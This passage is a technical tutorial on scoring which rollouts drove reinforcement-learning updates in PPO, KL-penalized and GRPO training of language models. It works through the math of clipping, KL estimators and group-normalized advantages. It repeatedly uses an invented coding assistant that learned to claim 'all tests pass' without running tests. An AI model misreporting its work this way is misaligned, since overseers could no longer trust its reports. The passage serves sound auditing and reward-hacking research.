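PPO computes a ratio for each token, so clipping can remove some of a response's tokens from an update and leave the rest. This can change whether the rollout raises or lowers the target. Take a rewarded response with advantage +1, in which one token has an alignment of +0.5 with the target and another has −0.2. At the start of the round they contribute +0.3 together, so the rollout raises the target. On a later pass, the first token's ratio has reached 1.25 and the second's is 1.02. The first is clipped and contributes nothing, while the second contributes −0.204, so the rollout now lowers the target.

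Clipping usually affects only a small share of tokens. *DCPO* (2025), a paper on adaptive clipping ranges, reports that after about 60 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave roughly 95% of its generated tokens a probability above 0.9. A token that starts at 0.9 can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, so a positive advantage can't push it past the upper clipping bound of 1.2. With a negative advantage, it would be clipped only after its probability fell below 0.72.

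The share of tokens clipped understates the effect on scores, though. Unlikely tokens have large gradients, so they contribute more to scores than nearly certain tokens, whose gradients are small. Their ratios can also change quickly. A rise in probability from 1% to 1.3% is enough to trigger clipping. When a behavior is still rare, the tokens that begin it are unlikely, so the first checkpoint may be least reliable for the early rollouts that an auditor most wants to score.

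*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports which tokens were clipped most often at one step of a training run. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which uses the same one-sided clipping. At step 50, they collected the tokens in rewarded responses that had lost their updates because their ratios exceeded 1.28, the run's upper limit. The 50 most frequent included "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead", along with digits, punctuation and common words such as "the". Words like "Wait" and "Instead" can open a new line of reasoning, so losing their updates may affect a score more than their number suggests. However, the list is based on how often each token was clipped, so common words may appear on it simply because they are common.

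### Value and entropy terms

The clipped objective is often only one part of what PPO optimizes. Schulman and colleagues describe a combined objective,

$$L_t - c_1 \big( V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}} \big)^2 + c_2 \, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$$

in which $V_\theta(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of future reward and $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is the value it should have predicted. $S$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its actions, and a bonus for entropy encourages exploration. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weights of the two extra terms.

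If the score uses the gradient of the combined objective, each term can contribute to a rollout's score. The value term affects a target such as a response's log-probability only if the critic and the policy share parameters. The entropy term depends on the states in the rollout, but not on the actions the policy sampled there or the reward they earned. A rollout with zero advantage can therefore still have a nonzero score.

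These terms all moved the parameters, so an auditor who wants the scores to add up to the actual change in the target has to include them. To find out what the policy learned from the rewards, an auditor should compute the clipped term separately. Otherwise, a rollout could rank highly because it visited situations where the entropy bonus was strong.

### Records that pull against the batch

Hu and colleagues score records instead of whole rollouts in their control tasks. A record contains one action, the state the agent took it in, and the associated reward and advantage. When the target is their proxy for expected return, they reuse the round's training records as test data.

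This reuse makes the score easy to interpret at the start of a round. Let $g_i = A_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the gradient from record $i$, and let $\bar{g}$ be the average of these gradients over the batch. The gradient of the return target is then $\bar{g}$, so the record's score is $g_i \cdot \bar{g}$. A negative score means that the record's gradient opposes the batch average. The scores average $\lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2$, which can't be negative, so the batch always looks helpful on average, whatever the quality of its advantages.

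In the grid game FrozenLake, many of the most harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign, and those records also had large errors in the size of the advantage. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MiniGrid, another navigation task, where some of the lowest-scoring records gave a positive advantage to a move away from the goal. They systematically compared the advantages with more careful estimates only in FrozenLake.

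The finding fits the formula, because if most advantages in a batch are roughly right, a record whose advantage has the wrong sign will tend to oppose the average. If most were wrong, the correct records would look harmful instead. Hu and colleagues argue that the aggregate is reasonably robust to individual errors, but they found that the scores became unreliable when PPO failed to improve. When performance dipped in one round of a driving task, removing the negatively scored records sometimes made the result worse.

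One experiment tested whether low-scoring records did harm by returning to the start of a round, removing the records with negative scores, and training again from the same parameters. This mostly led to higher returns than training on the full batch, while removing a similar number of records at random mostly led to lower ones. The comparison is fairly direct because the runs start from the same policy and later sampling can't affect the result.

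They then filtered every round of training. Across six control tasks, filtered runs needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO's best performance. Removing every negatively scored record was often not the best choice. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, removing only the worst eighth of these records reduced the rounds needed to reach a series of performance levels by an average of 28.2% ± 1.3%, compared with 8.9% ± 2.0% for removing all of them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing many records together differs from the sum of their individual effects, and a first-order score does not account for such interactions.

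Another filter dropped the records whose advantage had the wrong sign. It worked about as well as the gradient score in FrozenLake but made training worse than ordinary PPO in MiniGrid, perhaps because the agent visited each situation too rarely for the improved advantage estimates to be accurate. The gradient score may contain more information than the sign of the error, but noise in the estimates could also explain the difference.

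### I-PPO and reasoning episodes

Shu and colleagues brought the method to language models that solve reasoning problems. Their algorithm, Influence-Guided PPO or I-PPO, filters episodes (complete responses) by their scores against the validation set of human-preferred solutions. In each iteration:

1. The model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions, giving 512 episodes.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of each episode's full PPO loss, including the value and entropy terms, and takes its dot product with the validation gradient.
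3. It drops the episodes with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores, so that the average weight is 1.
4. The model trains on the remaining episodes for two passes.

The scoring comes before the updates, so the ratios in the clipped loss in step 2 are 1 and clipping does not affect the score. Shu and colleagues treat the advantages as fixed numbers and call the result a heuristic for filtering.

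They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results, with standard errors, on GSM8K (school mathematics), OlympiadBench (competition-level physics) and ECQA (everyday social reasoning). Exact match is the percentage of all sampled answers that were correct. Majority vote is the percentage of questions for which the most common sampled answer was correct.

| Model and benchmark | Measure | PPO | I-PPO |
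|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B, GSM8K | Exact match | 40.26 ± 0.85 | 46.10 ± 0.73 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | Exact match | 55.69 ± 0.45 | 68.26 ± 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OlympiadBench | Exact match | 14.84 ± 0.48 | 22.11 ± 0.43 |
| Phi-3-4B, ECQA | Exact match | 70.98 ± 1.27 | 76.78 ± 1.25 |
| Phi-3-4B, ECQA | Majority vote | 74.43 ± 0.35 | 74.34 ± 0.71 |

Shu and colleagues count 36 of 45 comparisons as statistically significant improvements, but they describe the errors as coming from five runs of the trained model. This suggests that the errors measure variation in testing rather than variation between training runs, which could be much larger.

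Dropping half the episodes at random gave worse results than I-PPO, so the gains don't come simply from training on less data. But I-PPO also used human-preferred solutions during reinforcement learning, which the PPO baseline did not. Favoring episodes whose gradients match those solutions is a kind of indirect imitation, and the comparison with random dropping does not control for it.

The scores distinguished between responses that had the same reward. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning in responses that reached the correct answer, and its labels matched human ones in 93 of 100 sampled cases. For LLaMA-3-8B on mathematics, 27% of the correct responses with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it could not have made this distinction. However, the validation solutions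 contained written-out reasoning, so the score may partly reflect how closely a response resembles their style.

### Why faster training is not enough

An auditor can't conclude from these results that a high score identifies a rollout that taught a particular behavior, because a filter succeeds if the rollouts it removes are worse on average than the ones it keeps. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 rollouts in a round of the invented coding assistant's training have faulty rewards. A score that finds 80 of them could greatly speed up training and still be useless for determining which of the other 900 taught the model to write "all tests pass" without running any tests.

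The filtering experiments also remove the wrong rollouts for this purpose. They take out rollouts that score badly for general performance, but an auditor's claim is usually about the rollouts that score highest for a specific behavior, which these experiments never remove.

A score can also help training for reasons unrelated to its target. It may mostly pick out rollouts with large gradients, wrong advantages or an unusual writing style. Random removal controls for the number of rollouts but not for these properties. In Nautiyal's experiments, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target behavior, worked about as well as the targeted scores.

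Filtering in every round also changes which rollouts the policy samples later. Better final performance may come from removing rollouts or from the better data that followed, and the final result alone doesn't show which.

A more direct test would remove the rollouts with the highest scores for one behavior, retrain from the same checkpoint, and measure how much less often the behavior appears. The comparison run should remove an equal number of rollouts that have similar gradient sizes and advantages but low scores for that behavior. Hu and colleagues' single-round experiment comes closest to this design, but it removed the lowest-scoring records and measured return.

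## Scoring a run with a KL penalty to a reference policy

A run with a KL penalty trades reward against distance from the reference policy. For a single prompt, it tries to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

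where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Programmers can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss, the function that the optimizer differentiates. The pull on the policy can be the same either way, but the TracIn scores of individual rollouts are not.

### The penalty in the reward

The older method is to subtract the penalty from the reward, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, recount. Each rollout's reward becomes

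$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and the run computes its advantages from these adjusted rewards. The TracIn formula stays the same, because the advantage already contains the penalty.

The penalty can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a response's task reward is 0.2 above the baseline, but the response is about 55 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so the log ratio is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, its penalty is 0.4. If the average penalty in the batch is 0.1, the advantage is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and training makes a successful response less likely. An auditor who reconstructed advantages from the task rewards alone would get the sign of this response's score wrong.

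### The penalty in the loss

GRPO made it common to put the penalty in the loss instead. The optimizer then adds the penalty's gradient to the reward gradient, and the change in the target function $f$ has two parts:

$$f(\theta_{t+1}) - f(\theta_t) \approx \underbrace{\frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} A_i \, \big[\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y_i \mid x_i) \cdot \nabla f(\theta_t)\big]}_{\text{reward part}} \; \underbrace{- \, \eta_t \beta \, \nabla \text{KL} \cdot \nabla f(\theta_t)}_{\text{penalty part}}$$

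The reward part is the sum of the rollouts' ordinary scores. The penalty part depends on the prompts, the policy and the reference, but not on any reward. It can change the policy even when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero.

The split is useful when an auditor suspects that some rewards were wrong, since correcting them changes only the reward part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this kind of correction during training by adjusting GRPO's reward coefficients for the error rate of an automatic answer checker, leaving the KL term unchanged.

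### The same total, divided differently

This example shows how the two methods divide the credit. A policy chooses among three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). It has one logit for each response, the reference is uniform, and $\beta = 0.1$. The target function is $\log \pi(b)$, whose gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2). A rollout of $b$ has a gradient alignment of 0.24, so with an advantage of 1 it contributes 0.24 times the learning rate. A rollout of $a$ or $c$ has an alignment of −0.36.

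With so few responses, the penalty's gradient can be computed exactly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the formula

$$\nabla \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here it is (−0.132, 0.264, −0.132). Its dot product with the target's gradient is 0.158, so the penalty contributes −0.0158 times the learning rate per step. This is about 7% as large as the rewarded rollout's contribution and has the opposite sign.

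The table shows what the penalty contributes, in units of the learning rate, when an update uses a single rollout. In the reward column, the baseline includes the average penalty.

| Sampled response | Exact penalty in the loss | Penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | −0.0158 | −0.0105 |
| $a$ or $c$ | −0.0158 | −0.0237 |
| Average over the policy | −0.0158 | −0.0158 |

A KL penalty in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference in the same way whichever response is sampled, while a penalty in the reward acts through the sampled response's advantage. The policy produces $a$ less often than the reference does, so the penalty raises $a$'s advantage, and making $a$ more likely lowers the probability of $b$. Rollouts of $a$ and $c$ therefore account for more of the fall in $\log \pi(b)$ than rollouts of $b$ do.

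The averages agree only if the current policy generated the rollouts. When a run makes several updates on one batch, the program usually calculates a penalty in the reward once, at sampling time, but recalculates a penalty in the loss at every update. PPO's clipping also blocks the gradient from a penalty in the reward, along with the rest of the advantage, but doesn't affect a separate penalty in the loss.

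### What happens if the score omits the penalty

If training starts from the reference policy, the penalty's gradient is zero at the first update, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the two policies are identical. The gradient usually grows as the policies diverge, although for a softmax policy it can shrink again when one response takes nearly all the probability. Even then, the penalty can matter more relative to the rewards. If the probability of $b$ in the example rises to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.05 each, the penalty's contribution shrinks to −0.0039 times the learning rate, but a rollout of $b$ with an advantage of 1 now contributes only 0.015 times the learning rate. The penalty's contribution has grown from 7% of the rollout's to 26%.

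Late in a run, the rewards and the penalty may balance. Tang and Munos give the policy at which this happens, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(R/\beta)$. If $b$ earns 0.11 more reward than $a$ and $c$, it is three times as likely as either of them, which gives the policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The reward part then averages +0.0158 times the learning rate per step, and the penalty part averages −0.0158 times the learning rate. Over another 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the reward scores alone would add up to a rise of 0.16 in $\log \pi(b)$, but the penalty would cancel this rise on average, leaving $\log \pi(b)$ unchanged.

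With the penalty in the reward, all three responses have the same adjusted reward at this point, so every advantage and every score is zero. An auditor would find many influential rollouts in one run and none in the other, even though neither policy is changing. Both sets of scores are correct, but the loss version shows the reward and the penalty opposing each other, while the reward version shows only their net effect.

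Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy during the run, which brings the penalty's gradient back to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each stage of training reaches its optimum, $k$ stages with such resets lead to the same policy as one stage with the penalty strength divided by $k$. This result doesn't explain why resets led to a much higher true reward than a weaker penalty did in the paper's experiments. To score a run with resets, an auditor needs to know which reference applied at each update.

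PPO has a different KL term that is easy to confuse with this one. Liu and colleagues write out a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty on the divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy. That penalty's gradient is zero at the start of every round, so a score from the start-of-round checkpoint misses it, as it misses clipping. The penalty to a fixed reference is usually already active at that checkpoint. Shu and colleagues describe a third use of KL in PPO, which is to end a round's updates early once the policy has moved too far from the sampling policy. This adds no gradient, but an auditor has to know how many updates took place.

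### Estimating the penalty from samples

A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the KL divergence from the ones it sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first estimator is correct on average but very noisy. For two bell curves that lie close together, Schulman found that its standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence, compared with about 1.4 times for the other two. The second is off on average by 0.2% for these curves, and by 25% when he moved them further apart. The third is correct on average and about as noisy as the second, so he concluded that it seems to be the best of the three.

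Schulman was estimating the value of the divergence. A loss needs its gradient, and an estimator can be good for one and bad for the other. The divergence depends on the parameters in two ways: they determine the quantity inside the average, and they determine which responses the policy samples. Automatic differentiation follows only the first. Tang and Munos show what this does to each estimator:

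- Differentiating $k_1$ gives $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero. The reference has dropped out completely, so there is no pull toward it.
- Differentiating $k_2$ gives the correct gradient on average, even though $k_2$ itself is biased.
- Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This also pulls the policy toward the reference, but combined with rewards it leads to a different final policy.

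When the current policy is also the sampling policy, each of these terms has the same effect as adding a number to the rollout's advantage. The next table gives the number for each term and the resulting contributions to $\log \pi(b)$ in the three-response example, again in units of the learning rate and with no baseline subtracted.

| Estimator | Added to the advantage | Rollout of $b$ | Rollout of $a$ or $c$ | Average |
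|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the loss | $-\beta$ | −0.0240 | +0.0360 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $\beta \log u$ | −0.0141 | −0.0184 | −0.0158 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $\beta(u-1)$ | −0.0107 | −0.0240 | −0.0160 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $-\beta(u-1-\log u)$ | −0.0034 | +0.0056 | +0.0002 |

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the same numbers as $k_2$ in the loss.

With $k_1$ in the loss, rollouts receive sizable penalty contributions that cancel on average. The scores should still include them because they move the parameters in any finite batch. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way and found that training became unstable at several penalty strengths, possibly because of the added noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, the pull toward the reference policy almost disappears in this example, because the penalty gradient is the correct gradient minus the gradient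 of the reversed divergence, and the two are nearly equal. Both models partly or completely collapsed when trained with this version.

The average for $k_3$ in the loss is very close to the correct value here because the policy is still fairly near the reference. At (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the average would be −0.0085 instead of −0.0039. Single rollouts can differ much more. If a response has probability 0.001 under the policy and 1/3 under the reference, $k_3$ in the loss adds about 33 to its advantage, while $k_2$ adds 0.58. One such rollout could dominate a ranking even if its reward contributed almost nothing.

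Experiments on language models show a similar dependence on distance. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found little difference between the correct gradient and the $k_3$ version, which they attribute to the policy staying near the reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two policies started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the $k_3$ version made little progress.

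### Credit within a response

Putting the penalty in the reward or in a separate loss also changes how much each token is penalized for moving away from the reference. Suppose a response has three tokens whose values of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ are 0.1, 2.0 and 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no discounting, a penalty in the reward adds −0.36 to the first token's weight, because that weight includes the penalties on all three tokens. A separate $k_2$ loss for each token adds only −0.01, because it uses only the first token's own log-ratio.

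The first token may have led the model into the unusual text, but the per-token loss doesn't account for this. Tang and Munos therefore call its gradient partial at best. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes adding the later tokens' penalties to each token's weight after GRPO has computed its advantages, so that the penalties don't alter the group's reward statistics. An auditor looking for the sentence that started a habit could get different results from these methods, even where the penalty's total effect is similar.

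### What current implementations use

GRPO's original form puts $k_3$ in the loss, which Shah and colleagues describe as a popular configuration. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem. When a run makes several updates per batch, the rollouts come from an older policy, but GRPO's penalty lacks the probability ratio that would correct for this.

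GRPO implementations no longer all apply the KL penalty in the same way. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) subtracts the log-ratio directly from the advantage in its objective. Shah and colleagues list settings that put $k_1$ in the reward for three widely used training libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta = 0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward beat putting $k_3$ in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. An auditor therefore can't infer the penalty formula from the name "GRPO" but can find it in the run's configuration or code.

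Other runs have no penalty to score. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes it to allow more exploration and save memory. Shah and colleagues report that the Prime-RL library also seems to have removed its KL loss term. There appears to be no reliable count of current runs that omit the penalty.

No published study appears to have measured how the penalty's position or estimator affects attribution. Liu and colleagues tested TracIn on KL-regularized PPO, but they define the KL term relative to the sampling policy rather than the reference policy. In I-PPO, the reference penalty is part of the reward and so enters every episode's score. Shu and colleagues compared I-PPO with other training methods, but this comparison doesn't show how much the penalty changed the ranking of episodes.

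## Scoring a GRPO run with group-normalized advantages

GRPO computes each response's advantage from the rewards of its group, the $G$ responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the baseline comes from the group rather than a critic, a response's score depends partly on the other responses to its prompt.

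At the first update on a fresh batch, when every probability ratio is 1, the score of rollout $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\eta}{G} \, A_i \, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the rollout's gradient alignment. Dividing by $G$ averages over the group. A KL penalty in the loss adds a separate term.

### Rare successes get large advantages

When rewards are simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the number of successes determines every advantage. If $k$ of the $G$ responses succeed, then

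$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For a group of eight, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success in a group of $G$ responses has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of 16. A lone failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$. The advantages largest in magnitude therefore go to successes on prompts that the policy nearly always fails and to failures on prompts that it nearly always solves.

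The same response can get very different scores depending on which other responses are sampled in its group. In a group of four, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 if the other three are wrong, 1.00 if one of them is also right, and 0.58 if two are. Within one group, though, all successes share the same advantage, as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) points out. A sound solution and a lucky guess in the same group therefore get the same advantage, and their scores can differ only through their gradient alignments.

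A single wrong reward can badly distort the advantages of a whole group. Suppose the invented coding assistant fails a task in all 16 attempts, but the automatic checker wrongly accepts one response that falsely claims "all tests pass". That response gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. If the checker had rejected it, all 16 advantages would have been zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, reports that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when a group's rewards are identical, flipping all of them leaves them identical and the group still produces no update, whereas flipping one creates an update where there should be none.

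The normalization also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of (0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) produce the same advantages as (1, 0, 0, 0), so a 0.01 difference in a reward model's output can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. An auditor who finds a high-scoring rollout should therefore check the raw rewards in its group. Many programs add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect unless the rewards are almost identical.

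### The group's total score

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, because deviations from a mean do. Subtracting the average alignment from every $a_i$ therefore leaves the group's total score unchanged, and the total becomes a covariance:

$$\sum_{i} \text{score}_i = \eta \, \frac{\text{Cov}(R, a)}{\sigma} = \eta \; \text{corr}(R, a) \; \sigma_a$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the alignments. The total is positive if the responses with higher rewards also had higher alignments. It doesn't matter how large the alignments are overall. If all the responses align strongly with the target, but equally so, the group doesn't move the target at all.

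This matters in practice because responses to the same prompt share much, such as their language, format and subject. The shared part of the alignment raises the scores of rewarded responses and lowers those of punished ones by the same total amount, so individual scores can be large even when the group's net effect is small.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing through the reward term. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

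Clipping can unbalance the update on later passes over the same batch. The advantages still sum to zero, but if clipping zeroes the gradients from the successes and not those from the failures, the remaining terms only push the model to make the failures less likely.

### A group of four rollouts

Suppose one of four responses succeeds, and its alignment with the target is twice that of the failures. With a learning rate of 1, the scores are:

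| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Alignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +1.732 | 0.2 | +0.087 |
| Each of three failures | 0 | −0.577 | 0.1 | −0.014 |
| Group total | | 0 | | +0.043 |

The successful response has an alignment of 0.2, of which 0.1 is common to all four responses. The failures' scores cancel the half of its score that comes from the shared 0.1, so the group's total comes entirely from the success's extra 0.1.

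If we remove the success, the three remaining rewards are all zero, and so are their advantages. The total falls from 0.043 to 0, which is a smaller drop than the success's own score of 0.087. If we kept the old advantages for the failures, the total would be −0.043, because the failures would still have negative advantages from being compared with a response that is no longer in the group.

Removing a failure gives a similar mismatch. The failure's score of −0.014 implies that the total would rise by 0.014 without it. But removing it changes the other advantages to (1.414, −0.707, −0.707), and the total, now averaged over three responses, is 0.047. This is a rise of only about 0.004, because the two remaining failures take on most of the removed one's penalty.

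Even the sign of this effect depends on how the program averages. If it still divides by four after the removal, the total falls to 0.035, and the failure looks useful because its presence raised the success's advantage. This can happen when a program averages over all the rollouts in a large batch, since removing one barely changes the denominator.

A second success makes the mismatch much larger. With rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and alignments (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the group's total is 0.050, and so is each success's score. Removing one success lowers the total by only 0.003, to 0.047, because the other success still supplies most of the contrast with the failures.

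### Frozen advantages, recomputed advantages or whole groups

An auditor can deal with this dependence in three ways. The simplest is to keep the advantages frozen at the values that training used, and to say so when reporting the scores. Frozen scores add up to the first-order effect of the actual update on the target. They also give the correct first-order effect of deleting a rollout's term from the loss after the program has computed the group's advantages. They don't estimate what would have happened if the rollout had never been in the group.

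Shu and colleagues avoided the problem by building their filter, I-PPO, on PPO instead of GRPO. They argue that removing a GRPO response would shift the baseline for its whole group and so change the other responses' gradients. They acknowledge that PPO implementations often couple rollouts too, for example by normalizing advantages across a batch, so they treat the advantages as fixed.

Recomputing the advantages without the rollout answers the question about removal from the group. It needs no new gradients, because the alignments at that checkpoint stay the same, and an auditor can do it with the logged rewards. The drawback is that the resulting scores no longer add up to the group's total:

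| | Frozen advantages | Recomputed advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.087 | +0.043 |
| Each failure | −0.014 | −0.004 |
| Sum | +0.043 | +0.032 |

The Shapley value would make the scores add up to the total again by averaging each rollout's marginal contribution over every smaller group. If a group of one counts as zero, the success gets 0.035 and each failure gets 0.003. These values differ from the ordinary first-order scores, which they would not in a plain policy-gradient run, because the advantages depend on which rollouts are in the group.

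Deleting a response is also slightly artificial, since GRPO would normally have sampled another in its place. If a similar failure replaced one of the failures, the group's total would not change. To estimate the effect of replacement properly, an auditor would have to sample more responses from that round's checkpoint and average over them.

Scoring whole groups avoids these choices. When advantages depend only on rewards within the group, removing one prompt and all its responses doesn't change any other group's advantages. The group scores still add up to the update's effect, and the Shapley argument applies to them. But a group score only identifies a prompt whose responses taught the model the behavior. To find out which response did, the auditor still has to compare the successes with the failures inside the group.

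The auditor of the coding assistant could sensibly rank the groups first, then list the frozen and recomputed scores of the responses in the highest groups. A response that ranks high only with frozen advantages may do so because of features the whole group shared, or it may have had near-copies that could have replaced it.

### The weight of a prompt's success rate

The group total also shows how much influence a prompt has at each level of difficulty. Let $\bar{a}_+$ be the average alignment of the $k$ successes and $\bar{a}_-$ that of the failures. The successes contribute

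$$\frac{\eta}{G} \cdot k \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} \; \bar{a}_+ = \eta \, \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \; \bar{a}_+$$

and the failures contribute the same expression with a minus sign and $\bar{a}_-$. For binary rewards, the fraction is exactly the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the group's total is

$$\eta \, \sigma \, (\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-)$$

Bay and Yearick prove the same identity for the gradient itself. A factor of $\sigma$ remains after dividing by $\sigma$ because the factor would be $\sigma^2$ without the division.

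If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, then $k/G$ approaches $p$ as the group grows, and the weight approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is highest, at 0.5, when the policy succeeds half the time, and falls to zero for prompts the policy always or never solves. Mahrooghi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient's size that is proportional to this weight. They caution that the weight alone doesn't determine the size, because the difference between the gradients of successes and failures also varies between prompts.

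Real groups are often small, so a prompt's weight in a single group can differ greatly from its average weight. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, a group of eight responses contains both successes and failures only about a third of the time. The $\sigma$ of such a mixed group is at least 0.33, not far below the maximum of 0.5. Averaged over all groups, this prompt has about a quarter of the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate, but averaged over mixed groups only, it has about three quarters. In a training log, hard prompts will therefore have many scores of zero and a few large ones, and a rerun with different samples could easily give the large scores to different prompts.

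Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick used records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, and 17% of groups of 64. About 11% of the problems had all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong. These figures come from one fixed model. During training, the share of silent groups changes as the policy learns to solve more of the prompts.

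### Why gradient size follows reward variation

A mixed group of four has a $\sigma$ of either 0.43 or 0.50, while a silent group has a $\sigma$ of zero. In small groups, any variation in the rewards therefore gives the group close to full weight.

The size of a whole update depends largely on how many of its groups had mixed rewards. The gradient grows in proportion to the number of mixed groups if they push the parameters in the same direction, and roughly with the square root of that number if their directions are unrelated. Nautiyal describes this mechanism and adds that normalization fixes the scale of the advantages but not the size of the gradient, which still depends on each response's log-probability gradient.

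Dot products grow with the size of the gradients, which is a problem for attribution. Anything that makes rewards vary, such as a bonus for some responses, enlarges the updates in which it occurs. Rollouts from those updates may then rank high for many targets, including ones unrelated to the bonus. Gradient size alone could therefore produce what looks like attribution in Nautiyal's experiments. An auditor can check for this by seeing whether the same rollouts rank high for an unrelated target.

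### Dropping the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", uses the advantage $R_i - \mu$ without dividing by $\sigma$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than the gradient of expected reward would. Without the division, a prompt's weight is $p(1-p)$ in large groups. The table compares the two weights, each relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate.

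| Success rate | GRPO weight | Dr. GRPO weight | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 8% |

GRPO still gives evenly split prompts the most weight, so its "difficulty bias" is a bias only relative to the expected reward. According to Bay and Yearick, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

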